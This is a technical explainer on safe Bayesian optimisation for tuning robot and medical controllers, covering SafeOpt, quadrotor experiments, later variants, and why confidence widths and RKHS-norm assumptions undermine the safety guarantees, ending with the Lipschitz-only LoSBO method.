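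Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz constant causes problems whether it is set too low or too high. If the true constant is 4 and the engineer enters 2, a correct lower bound of 0.8 at 0 certifies the setting 0.4, where the score could be as low as −0.8. Entering 4 as a precaution when the true constant is 2 halves every certified distance, so the safe set in the example ends at 0.9 instead of 1.3. The RKHS norm is even harder to judge, because it has no direct physical meaning. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms while that safety depends on a numerical bound on this norm.

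## How was the algorithm adapted to real machines, and how did it perform?

The original SafeOpt needs a Lipschitz constant and uses one score for both safety and performance, and both features cause trouble on a robot. Two papers on a small drone changed these features, and later variants changed how the algorithm chooses its trials.

### Thirty flights with two gains

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot. They tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a drone with four rotors, while overhead cameras measured its motion. The controller computes a desired pitch angle

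$$u=k_1(x-r)+k_2\dot x$$

from the drone's position $x$, its target position $r$ and its velocity $\dot x$. The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ were the controller parameters. The manufacturer's own software then turned the pitch angle into motor commands. Its inner workings were unknown, so the team had no accurate model from which to calculate the best gains.

The search space was a grid of 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1. It deliberately included positive gains, which are certain to crash the drone. The only known safe pair was (−0.4, −0.4), which was stable but performed poorly. In each flight the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and the cost combined its position error, velocity, pitch, angular velocity and control effort. The score compared this cost with 95 per cent of the initial controller's cost, and the safety threshold was zero. The purpose was to rule out gains that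 fly much worse than the initial ones. (Taken literally, the printed formula would require a cost 5 per cent below the initial one, which the initial controller itself would fail. The accompanying explanation only makes sense for a threshold slightly below the initial performance.)

In 30 flights, no pair of gains scored below the threshold. The first three flights stayed close to the starting pair, because the GP needs measurements there before it can certify anything further away. Later flights were spread more coarsely over the safe set, and the algorithm then refined its estimate near the best pair. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with the pair (0.1, 0.1), where the GP is most uncertain and the drone is unstable. With the tuned gains, the drone reaches its new position quickly and smoothly, which it did not do with the initial gains. The paper shows this improvement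 in recorded flights and gives no percentage.

Thirty flights without a failure are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If every flight fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ flights is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

The limit is 9.5 per cent for 30 flights and about 6 per cent for 50. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take 299 flights without a failure. Real flights are also not independent, since a badly chosen kernel can make several of them fail together. The theorem concerns whole learning campaigns, and these 30 flights make up only one. It would take 59 complete campaigns without a violation to support a failure probability below 5 per cent per campaign.

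### A safe set without a Lipschitz constant

The first change was to read the safe set directly from the GP's bounds:

$$S_n=S_0\cup\{a\in\mathcal A:\ \ell_n(a)\ge h\}.$$

The adapted algorithm treats a setting as safe only if its own lower bound is high enough, whereas the original uses a Lipschitz constant to extrapolate from a neighbouring setting. The kernel already expresses how quickly the score can change, so the Lipschitz constant was a second guess about the same property.

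With the GP's own bounds, the engineer no longer has to choose a Lipschitz constant, which could be wrong, but the steps do not necessarily get longer. In the pendulum example with a single score of 0.9 at a gain of 10, the GP's bounds certify gains up to about 0.3 away, while the Lipschitz rule with the correct constant of 0.5 would certify gains up to almost 0.4 away.

Potential expanders also need a new definition. For a certified setting $a$, the computer adds an imaginary, noise-free measurement equal to the upper bound $u_n(a)$ and recalculates the GP. If this would lift the lower bound of some uncertified setting above the threshold, $a$ is a potential expander. Repeating the calculation for thousands of settings is slow. But SafeOpt only runs the setting with the widest interval, so the program can check candidates in order of decreasing interval width and stop at the first expander.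 With this shortcut, choosing the next flight took well under a second on an ordinary laptop.

In their 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that this version is safe, but not that it explores the whole safely reachable region, which the original theorem also guaranteed. The practical version no longer intersects each confidence interval with the earlier ones. The algorithm can therefore correct an early mistake, because a setting once certified as safe can lose that status when new data lower the prediction.

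### A crash, and separate safety measures

The 2016 paper also covers a more sophisticated controller for the same drone. The controller's two parameters are a time constant $\tau$, where smaller values make the drone react more aggressively, and a damping ratio $\zeta$, which limits oscillation. The score was the root-mean-square position error during the same one-metre move.

At first, the tracking error was also the only safety measure. The algorithm certified time constants as low as 0.3, down from 0.9 at the start, because aggressive control reduces this error. But high gains also amplify measurement noise. The drone had a serious crash, and the team ended the run. The crash does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the chosen measure stays above its threshold, and no algorithm of this kind can detect a danger that the engineer has left out.

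The remedy was to give each danger a safety measure of its own. With safety measures $g_1,\dots,g_q$, each shifted so that its threshold is zero, the safe set becomes

$$S_n=S_0\cup\{a\in\mathcal A:\ \ell_n^{i}(a)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i=1,\dots,q\},$$

where $\ell_n^i$ is the lower bound on $g_i$. Every flight yields a measurement of each function, and the algorithm runs the setting with the widest interval for any of them. If the functions have different units, the engineer can divide each width by the function's prior standard deviation, because otherwise the one with the largest numbers dominates the choice.

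For the drone, the new measure was 0.5 minus the highest angular velocity in radians per second, since a drone that oscillates around its target turns quickly. The drone can hardly complete the move without reaching 0.4 radians per second, which leaves a margin of only about 0.1. With this measure, the algorithm stopped expanding before the drone violated a limit. It tried higher damping ratios instead of smaller and smaller time constants, and found that more damping made a slightly smaller time constant safe.

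In another experiment, the drone flew a circle with a radius of one metre at one metre per second. The tracking error limit was 0.2 metres, and the angular velocity limit was unchanged. The initial controller lagged behind the moving target and flew too small a circle, but the tuned one followed the target much more closely. All flights stayed within both limits.

The team then added the flying speed to the GP as an extra input, called a context. The kernel multiplies the similarity of two settings by the similarity of their speeds, so a flight at one speed also gives information about slightly higher speeds. Each new flight used the highest speed for which the GP certified at least one setting as safe. The drone safely reached 1.8 metres per second, 80 per cent faster than before. Above that speed, the tracking error exceeded its limit. The best settings were less aggressive at higher speeds,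 so a single tuning for all speeds would have been either slow or unsafe.

### Expanding first and optimising afterwards

The uncertainties of different functions are hard to compare even after rescaling. A robot hand may have a temperature limit as its safety measure and gripping force as its performance measure, and there is no rule for how many degrees of uncertainty equal one newton. StageOpt, the algorithm from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoids the comparison because its first stage uses only the safety measures. The second stage runs an ordinary method, such as the upper-confidence rule, inside the certified set. The first stage needs no performance score, which is useful in a clinic where patients can at first report only whether a treatment is comfortable.

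The main simulation used a grid of 25 by 25 settings. For each of several set-ups, the team drew 30 random combinations of performance and safety functions and started from 10 random safe settings for each, with 100 trials per run. The first stage ended when the safe set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner, though the differences were modest. A third method, constrained expected improvement, controls only the risk of each single trial. To match a 10 per cent risk over the whole run, the team had to limit the risk to 0.1 per cent per trial, which made the method so conservative that it missed the optimum.

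The same paper reports a test on a patient paralysed in all four limbs, who underwent 564 trials of spinal-cord stimulation over ten weeks to improve grip. StageOpt chose the pattern of active electrodes, using comparisons between treatments instead of numerical scores. It never selected an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice.

If the 564 trials were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.5 per cent, far lower than for the drone. But the trials all come from a single patient. The physicians also believed that the algorithm had reached the entire safe region after 300 to 400 trials, so the remaining trials carried little risk and provide little evidence of how safely the method expands that region.

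### Testing safety only where the optimiser wants to go

Like SafeOpt, StageOpt expands the safe set in every direction. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause proposed an add-on called GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), which lets an ordinary optimiser choose the target point.

GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the settings that the data already certify. The optimistic set also contains those that the data might still certify later. A setting $a'$ belongs to it if some setting $a$ already in the set satisfies

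$$u_n(a)-L\,|a-a'|-\varepsilon\ \ge\ h,$$

with the upper bound in place of the lower one. The optimiser proposes any setting from the optimistic set. If the proposal is already certified, the machine runs it. Otherwise GoOSE runs certified settings that could extend the safe set towards the proposal. It continues until it has either certified the proposal or shown that no safe path leads there at accuracy $\varepsilon$, in which case the optimiser has to propose something else.

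In the one-gain example, SafeOpt ran eight trials on the right-hand edge, where the scores were falling steadily. GoOSE would run trials there only if the optimiser's model still allowed for a high score beyond that edge. In the worst case, the optimiser proposes points everywhere, and GoOSE's guaranteed limit on the number of trials is then of the same kind as SafeOpt's.

Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE only in simulation. On 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two variables, it came close to the best reachable score faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger with two variables, where the safe set has a longer edge, more of which is irrelevant. They also tested GoOSE on finding safe routes across maps. In 800 artificial grid worlds, it needed 2.5 times fewer measurements to find a first route than an earlier method that explores without a goal. On terrain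 data from Mars, where a simulated rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 25 degrees, it needed 30 per cent as many measurements as the earlier method. These tests support exploring with a goal, but route-finding differs from controller tuning because the rover can only move between neighbouring places.

### Choosing trials by what they reveal about safety

The width of an interval is an imperfect measure of how informative a trial will be, because a setting's value can be very uncertain but still so far above the threshold that another measurement cannot change any decision. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues therefore directly measure how much a trial at one setting would reveal about the safety of another.

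Let $\Psi(z)$ equal one if the setting $z$ is safe and zero if it is not. The entropy $H_n[\Psi(z)]$ measures how uncertain this yes-or-no answer is after $n$ trials. It is highest, at $\ln 2\approx0.69$, when both answers are equally likely. The expected benefit of measuring a score $y$ at setting $a$ is the average reduction in this entropy,

$$I_n(a;z)=H_n[\Psi(z)]-\mathbb E_y\big[H_{n+1}[\Psi(z)\mid a,y]\big],$$

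and the next trial is the certified setting that gives the largest reduction for any $z$:

$$a_{n+1}=\arg\max_{a\in S_n}\ \max_{z}\ I_n(a;z).$$

The average over all possible scores has no exact formula. With a threshold of zero, the method replaces the entropy by

$$H_n[\Psi(z)]\approx \ln 2\cdot\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\pi\ln 2}\,\frac{\mu_n(z)^2}{\sigma_n(z)^2}\Big),$$

which makes the average easy to compute. The approximation is close. If the prediction is two standard deviations above the threshold, the true entropy is 0.109 and the formula gives 0.110.

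This criterion needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a grid, and it accounts for measurement noise that differs between settings. An interval's width does not reflect this noise, so a method based on width may keep returning to a setting where each measurement provides little information.

The main comparison used 100 random functions of two variables with 100 trials each. The new criterion certified at least as much of the search space as StageOpt's exploration stage did with any of the Lipschitz constants tested, and StageOpt's results depended heavily on that constant. The new criterion did about as well as the expander rule that Berkenkamp and colleagues had used on the drone, so its benefit over that rule is small when the noise is the same everywhere.

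Bottero and colleagues also tuned two gains of a simulated pendulum under a limit on its angular velocity. After 50 trials, the algorithm had certified the full set of safe gains. On a simulated cart with a pole and three gains, it needed about as many trials as StageOpt. All these tests used a confidence width of 2, which limits the risk of each trial but not of the whole series. The rate of safety violations was similar for all the methods.

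The criterion only guides exploration, so *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* combines it with a second criterion, max-value entropy search, which measures how much a trial would reveal about the best achievable score. The combined algorithm provably learns the best safely reachable score to any desired accuracy.

### Reaching a separate safe region

None of the variants so far can cross a band of unsafe settings, so in the one-gain example they all miss the peak at 3. GoSafe and its successor GoSafeOpt (Sukhija and colleagues, 2023) can sometimes reach such a peak. They use the state during the trial, which SafeOpt ignores.

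If a certified controller completes a run safely, and the motion depends only on the current state and the controller, then the same controller is also safe when it takes over at any state the system visited during that run. Each run therefore provides a list of states from which that controller can serve as a backup.

The algorithm can then try an uncertified setting, say 2.8, while a monitor compares the current state $x_t$ with the listed states. The trial may continue as long as some listed state $x_b$ with backup setting $a_b$ satisfies a condition of the form

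$$\ell_n(a_b)-L_x\big(\|x_t-x_b\|+d\big)\ \ge\ h.$$

Here $L_x$ limits how much the safety measure can change per unit of distance between states, and $d$ is the furthest the system can move before the next check. Once no listed state satisfies the condition, the backup controller takes over and the trial at 2.8 ends. If the run finishes without the backup controller taking over, 2.8 is safe and becomes a second starting point, from which the safe set can grow in the usual way.

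If a pendulum's backup controller has a lower bound of 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and an $L_x$ of 0.05 per degree, and angular velocity is ignored, the margin of 0.3 covers six degrees. If the pendulum can move two degrees between checks, it must stay within four degrees of a listed state.

For such a jump, the monitor needs the full state at every check, and the engineer has to supply another Lipschitz constant, with respect to the state. The safety measure has to describe the worst moment of a run, because with an average, the monitor would detect a problem too late. The jump succeeds only if the new controller keeps the system near states that earlier runs have visited, so even a good controller will trigger the backup if it moves the machine in an entirely different way.

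GoSafe also explores different starting states, which becomes impractical when the state has many components. GoSafeOpt avoids this exploration by using the states that safe runs already pass through. Stenger and colleagues list a hardware test of GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm in simulation and on hardware.

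### How often do engineers use the safe variants?

The 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimisation tuned a controller directly on hardware. Of these, 57 used the method without any extension, and only 16 used safe exploration. Another 10 learned constraints that the algorithm was allowed to violate during tuning, and 5 dealt explicitly with crashes. The following breakdown matches the review's list of safe studies with its list of applications. A few studies appear under two applications.

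| Application | Studies | With safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Walking, crawling and other locomotion | 28 | 2 |
| Industrial and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Robotic manipulation | 17 | 1 |
| Automotive | 5 | 1 |
| Medical | 17 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

Safe exploration is most common in industrial control, where five studies used it on a free-electron laser, two precision motion systems, a current and voltage controller, and an electric motor. The laboratory demonstrators that used it include three quadrotor studies and a miniature racing car. None of the 17 medical studies used it, although they involve people and most concern prostheses, exoskeletons and other assistive devices. The review does not claim to be exhaustive outside the main control and robotics venues, and its medical list does not include the StageOpt trial. Even so, most engineers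 evidently manage without a safety certificate. They can often exclude dangerous settings by narrowing the search range, or accept that some runs will fail.

Stenger and colleagues report that most applications of safe exploration fix the confidence width at a constant such as 2 or 3, because the widths that the proofs require are often too conservative. They judge that this often invalidates the guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

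Many of the studies also fix the kernel's length scales and the noise level before the first trial, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimisation often re-estimates them from the data. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed them for the drone because bounds from re-estimated values may fail to contain the true function. The most common choice is a Matérn kernel with short length scales. This kernel allows rougher functions than the one in the pendulum example, and the short length scales make the algorithm take small steps. But choosing fixed values well depends on the engineer's prior knowledge. In one of the 16 studies, on an autonomous racing car, the researchers reported safety violations and attributed them to badly chosen values. The reviewers note that it is not always clear how to choose the values for a truly unknown function.

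## Why can a provably safe algorithm still try an unsafe setting?

The safety theorem for SafeOpt assumes that the confidence width β is large enough for the GP's bounds to contain the true function. There is a formula for such a width, but it includes the RKHS norm of the unknown function, which nobody knows in practice. Most programs therefore set β to a constant such as 2, and the theorem no longer applies to them.

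### What a GP's own error bars cover

Setting β = 2 does not make a learning campaign 95 per cent safe, even though about 95 per cent of the probability in a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean.

The 95 per cent applies to one setting at one moment, whereas SafeOpt relies on the intervals at all settings holding after every trial. If the 41 intervals in the one-gain example each failed independently with a probability of 5 per cent, all would hold at once only 12 per cent of the time. Neighbouring errors are correlated, so the real figure is higher, but it cannot exceed 95 per cent. Every trial also produces a new set of intervals that can fail.

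The percentage is also an average over functions, because GP regression treats the unknown function as a random draw from the prior. An engineer has one machine and one function. Suppose the intervals always hold for 95 out of 100 functions and never for the other five. The average is still 95 per cent, but an engineer whose machine has one of those five functions gets invalid bounds in every campaign. SafeOpt needs a guarantee for one fixed function, which statisticians call frequentist, rather than an average over the prior, which they call Bayesian.

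### The width that the theory requires

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved the frequentist bound that most analyses of SafeOpt now use. They treat the GP prior as a mere aid to designing the algorithm and assume instead that $f$ is a fixed function with an RKHS norm of at most $B$. For a kernel with $k(a,a)\le 1$, the following then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all settings $a$ and all trials $n$ at once:

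$$|\mu_{n-1}(a)-f(a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(a),\qquad \beta_n=B+R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{n-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)} .$$

$R$ bounds the noise level. For normally distributed noise, $R$ is the standard deviation, and for noise that never exceeds a certain size, $R$ can be that size. The theorem sets the GP's noise variance $\lambda$ slightly above 1, regardless of the actual noise.

The formula has two parts because the prediction has two sources of error. The GP's mean is a weighted sum of past scores, and each score is a true value plus noise. With $\mathbf w$ for the weights, $\mathbf f_n$ for the true values at the tried settings and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon_n$ for the noise,

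$$\mu_n(a)-f(a)=\big(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf f_n-f(a)\big)+\mathbf w^{\top}\boldsymbol\varepsilon_n .$$

The error in brackets would remain even with perfect measurements, because a finite number of scores does not determine the function in between. Its size is at most $B\sigma_n(a)$. The last term is the error due to noise, which the square root limits. The information gain $\gamma$ appears there because noise can distort the prediction in more ways as the data cover more of the function. The proof also allows the algorithm to choose each setting in response to earlier noisy scores, as SafeOpt does. The term $\ln(1/\delta)$ grows as the required certainty increases, and the 1 is a by-product of the proof.

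A better proof cannot remove the first part. Far from all data, the GP predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but a function of norm 10 can have a value of 10 there, well outside the two-standard-deviation interval from −2 to 2. If the engineer knows only that the function's norm is at most $B$, a valid interval there must extend at least $B$ on either side of 0.

Srinivas and colleagues had earlier used a far larger width for the same purpose, $\sqrt{2B^2+300\,\gamma_{n-1}\ln^3(n/\delta)}$. With a norm of 2, noise of at most 1, an information gain of 5 and $\delta=0.05$, their width is 568 at the twentieth trial, whereas the formula of Chowdhury and Gopalan gives 6.2.

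One practical obstacle remained, because $\gamma$ depends on the most informative possible set of trials, which is hard to find. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, pointed out that a controller needs its bounds only after the data have arrived. The program can then use the settings it has actually tried. In the slightly more general form that Fiedler and colleagues gave in 2024, and for $\lambda\le1$, the width after $n$ trials is

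$$\beta=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(\mathbf I+\tfrac1\lambda\mathbf K_n\Big)+2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

The logarithm of the determinant is twice $I$, the information gained from the actual trials. A computer can calculate it in moments for the few dozen trials of a typical campaign.

The resulting widths can be moderate. In the 2021 tests, with 50 measurements, a noise level of 0.5 and functions of norm 2, β averaged 4.20 when the permitted failure probability $\delta$ was 0.1 and 4.88 when it was 0.0001. The bounds contained the true function in all 10,000 data sets generated for each of 50 functions. The assumed norm affects β far more than the choice of $\delta$ does. Doubling the norm would have added 2 to β, whereas cutting $\delta$ by a factor of a thousand added only 0.68.

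Even a moderate width can slow a cautious algorithm down. In the pendulum example, suppose the algorithm has a single score of 0.9 at a gain of 10, with a noise variance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5. With β = 2, it could certify gains up to 0.3 away. For a norm of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives β = 4.26, and the lower bound falls to 0.47, below the threshold, even at the tried gain. After a second score of 0.9, the algorithm can certify gains up to about 0.11 away, compared with about 0.36 for β = 2. Researchers are still working on better bounds. For example, *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives a new one for normally distributed noise.

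### What happens with a width of 2

Engineers had reasons to avoid the formulas. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* mentions that the older bound has large constants and the newer one is hard to evaluate. The drone experiments used β = 2, the first GoSafe paper used 3, and GoSafeOpt used 4. According to the 2024 study, no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants was known to use a valid width, and the description of the original 2015 experiments suggests that they too relied on some rule of thumb. The 2017 pendulum study, which used Lyapunov-based learning, also used a fixed β.

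In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues tested this shortcut on 100 random functions of one variable, each generated with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 so that the correct value of $B$ was known. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP with the correct kernel, and checked whether the bounds with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the bounds failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, because the bounds almost always held for some functions and failed most of the time for others.

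A bound can fail without causing an unsafe trial, for instance if the function rises above its upper bound or if the error lies in a region the algorithm never approaches. The team therefore also ran SafeOpt. They set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the range was always unsafe. They also gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10 per cent above the true one, so that only β was wrong. For one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

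They then repeated the runs with a valid width for $\delta=0.01$. With the true norm of 10, none of the 10,000 runs was unsafe, although the guarantee would have allowed about 100. With an assumed norm of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, 1,338 runs were unsafe. This second failure is harder to spot because the program uses the correct formula and reports 99 per cent certainty.

The counts of 2,862 and 1,338 come from the worst of the 100 functions. The following table also gives the averages. A final performance of 100 per cent means the algorithm found the best setting overall, and 0 per cent means a score at the safety threshold.

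| Confidence width | Exploration never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| Formula, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Formula, true norm 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula, assumed norm 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The guarantee applies to each function separately, and with an assumed norm of 2.5, the failure rate for the worst function is 13 times too high. The average failure rate is 0.86 per cent, below the 1 per cent that the engineer asked for, so someone who tested the algorithm on many functions and looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee holds.

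Valid bounds can also prevent exploration. Even with exactly the right norm, almost a third of the runs never began to explore, because the intervals were too wide to certify any setting beyond the starting points. A fixed width of 2 performs better on average because it lets the algorithm try settings whose safety the theorem does not guarantee.

### Why an engineer cannot supply the norm

These experiments could use the true norm because the researchers had built the functions themselves. On a real machine, somebody has to enter a number before the first trial, and no measurement can confirm that it is high enough. Exact values $\mathbf f$ at finitely many settings, with the kernel matrix $\mathbf K$ between those settings, only give a lower limit:

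$$\|f\|_k\ \ge\ \sqrt{\mathbf f^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf f}.$$

If the pendulum scored exactly 0.9 at a gain of 10 and 0.8 at 10.1, the norm would have to be at least 2.2. It could also be 200, if the function changes abruptly at settings nobody has tried. Real scores are noisy, so even the lower limit is uncertain. Collecting more data first doesn't solve this, because those trials would have to be safe too.

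Engineers often know things about a machine that they have not measured, such as how sensitive it is to a change of gain. The difficulty is translating this knowledge into a norm. For kernels that depend only on the distance between two inputs, mathematicians can write the norm in terms of the frequencies that make up the function:

$$\|f\|_k^2=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int\frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{\hat k(\omega)}\,d\omega .$$

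Here $\hat f$ and $\hat k$ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. For the kernel in the pendulum example, $\hat k(\omega)$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\ell^2\omega^2/2}$, so rapid variation greatly increases the norm. With a length scale of 2, a ripple that repeats about every two units of gain contributes about 8,000 times as much to the norm as an equally large slow trend. A ripple only a thousandth as high as the trend can therefore contribute eight times as much, even though it would be lost in the measurement noise. Engineers cannot rule out such ripples from experience.

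Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm, including this one, and found none that converts realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper limit, except in trivial cases. Researchers in learning-based control already knew of this problem, but work on safe Bayesian optimisation had not addressed it. One reason may be that many other uses of kernels in machine learning do not need the limit. For example, proving that a regression method converges usually requires only that the norm is finite. SafeOpt, however, uses the limit to calculate which settings are safe.

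Assuming a very large norm as a precaution does not help, because the algorithm may then never start. With an assumed norm of 10, the pendulum would need 12 trials at a gain of 10, all scoring 0.9, before the lower bound at that gain rose above the threshold of 0.5. In the table above, doubling the correct norm raised the share of runs that never started from 30 to 68 per cent. Since the norm has no physical meaning, an engineer also cannot tell whether a guess of 20 is cautious or reckless. The 2024 study concludes that safety should not depend on the norm, and proposes an algorithm called LoSBO that uses a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise instead.

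### When the kernel is wrong

The norm is defined only relative to a kernel, which the engineer also has to choose. Choosing a general family of kernels is fairly harmless, because some kernels can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. Choosing the length scale requires more care.

If the assumed length scale is too long, the true function may not have a finite norm, in which case every value of $B$ is wrong. For example, a single bump with a length scale of 0.2 has an infinite norm under the same type of kernel with a length scale of 0.5. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) tested this combination on 50 functions. The bounds failed more often than permitted for 6 of them with $\delta=0.01$ and for 13 with $\delta=0.0001$. The computed width also fell, from 4.45 to 4.16 for $\delta=0.01$. A longer length scale implies stronger correlations, which make the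 determinant smaller, so the bounds narrow even though they are less reliable.

The 2024 study repeated the exercise with SafeOpt itself, using a valid formula for β and a length scale four times too long. It reports unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but also gives 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the average across functions cannot exceed the rate for the worst one. Either way, roughly one run in ten was unsafe for at least some functions, when the engineer had asked for one in a hundred.

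A length scale that is too short is much less dangerous, because the function still has a finite norm. The 2021 paper states that the bound then holds unchanged, but with one controller parameter the norm can rise by a factor of up to the square root of the ratio between the two length scales. A bump with a length scale of 0.5 has norm 1 under its own kernel and 1.36 under one with a length scale of 0.2, so a careful engineer would increase $B$ accordingly. In the test of this case, the bounds contained the true function every time. Progress is slower, however, because each trial gives less information about nearby settings. When the 2024 team made the length scale five times too short, performance suffered more than when it was too long.

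One could also widen the bounds to allow for an error in the kernel. The 2021 paper proves such a bound, and it held in every repetition of the difficult test. However, the intervals were about 95 units wide on average, which is too wide to certify any setting as safe, because the functions have a norm of 2 and only take values between −2 and 2.

A test can miss the problem, depending on how the researchers generate their functions. A common method is to add up a few randomly placed kernel bumps. With these functions, the 2021 team found no excess failures even when the length scale was too long. The failures appeared only when the team combined functions from a basis of the same function space, which produced bumpier curves. Good results on randomly generated functions are therefore weak evidence of safety unless the test includes difficult ones.

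### What success on hardware supports

Many engineers would reply that fixed widths work. The drone made 30 flights with β = 2 and never fell below its threshold, and other teams have tuned pendulums, motors and legged robots in a similar way. The functions in the failure tests were also demanding, with a length scale of about a seventh of the search range and a norm of 10. A well-designed controller's score may vary more gently, in which case a width of 2 or 3 may be enough for that function, though not for every function the assumptions allow.

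The critics accept the record of success but don't think it shows that a constant β is safe. If a team adjusts β by trial and error until the violations stop, it has already broken the constraints, which hard safety doesn't allow. If it reuses a value that worked elsewhere, it assumes that the new machine resembles the old ones. Fiedler and colleagues note that nobody knows how to derive a constant β from properties of the real system, whereas each term in the formula at least has a definite meaning.

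The hardware experiments therefore support a weaker claim, that SafeOpt with a fixed width explores cautiously. Fiedler and colleagues and Stenger and colleagues agree on this. Caution is often enough for a laboratory robot that needs a new propeller after a bad flight, but not when a single unsafe trial could injure a patient. Neither a fixed width nor a guessed norm justifies quoting the theorem's $1-\delta$ as the probability that no unsafe trial will occur.

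## Can the guarantee rest on assumptions an engineer can check?

Removing the RKHS norm from the safety calculation requires either making another assumption or accepting some unsafe trials, and researchers have tried both. Engineers can judge some of the replacement assumptions better than others, but a test on the machine could show only a few to be false before relying on them causes damage.

### A slope and a noise limit

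Together with their failure experiments, Fiedler and colleagues proposed LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which takes the GP out of the safety calculation. The engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the size of the measurement noise. When a trial at $a_n$ returns the score $y_n$, the safe set grows to

$$S_{n+1}=S_n\cup\{a'\in\mathcal A:\ y_n-E-L\,|a_n-a'|\ge h\}.$$

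Suppose the safety threshold is 0, the measured score is 0.9, the noise is at most 0.1 and the Lipschitz constant is 2. The true score is then at least 0.8 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so every setting within a distance of 0.4 is safe. The general proof is just as short:

$$f(a')\ \ge\ f(a_n)-L\,|a_n-a'|\ \ge\ y_n-E-L\,|a_n-a'|\ \ge\ h .$$

These steps are the same as in SafeOpt's safety proof, except that the lower bound on $f(a_n)$ is the measured score minus $E$. This bound always holds because the noise can raise a score by at most $E$. The guarantee is therefore deterministic, and no trial is unsafe if $L$ and $E$ are correct.

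The GP still chooses the next trial within the safe set, using the same lists of potential maximisers and expanders as SafeOpt. But a bad kernel or a narrow confidence width can now only slow the search. The engineer can adjust β or re-estimate the length scales during a campaign, whereas doing so under SafeOpt would endanger the machine.

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO on the same random functions as SafeOpt. They calculated each Lipschitz constant from the function itself, so the proof's guarantee applied and no run was unsafe. LoSBO failed to start exploring in only 0.018 per cent of runs, whereas SafeOpt with a valid confidence width failed to start in almost a third. LoSBO's final performance of 90.9 per cent was even slightly better than SafeOpt's with the unsafe fixed width of 2.

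These tests suited LoSBO because the noise never exceeded 0.01. A GP averages out noise over repeated trials, whereas LoSBO subtracts the full limit $E$ from every measurement. Repeating a trial therefore helps LoSBO only if the new score is higher. With a noise limit of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the measured score of 0.9 would certify a distance of only 0.2.

LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of coming close to the best reachable setting, because the proof of that guarantee needs the GP's intervals to certify new settings as well. In LoSBO, the GP's interval at a setting can become very narrow while every measurement there, minus $E$, is still too low to certify anything new. The algorithm may then stop choosing that setting, although more trials there could have enlarged the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such cases exist but found none in their experiments. If a search gets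 stuck, the engineer can try a different β without risking safety.

### Can an engineer know the two numbers?

An engineer can safely estimate the noise limit by repeating trials at a known safe setting and measuring how much the score varies. Entering a higher value may still help. Suppose a certified setting has a true score of 0.05 and noise lowers the measurement to −0.05. The setting is safe, but the operator sees a violation and may trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling $E$ to avoid such false alarms, since the true score of every newly certified setting then exceeds the threshold by at least the original noise limit. In the example, this shortens the certified distance from 0.4 to 0.35.

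Normally distributed noise has no upper limit. If the engineer sets $E$ to four standard deviations, a score will be too high by more than $E$ about three times in 100,000 trials. Over 100 trials, the assumption has about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, so the guarantee is no longer deterministic.

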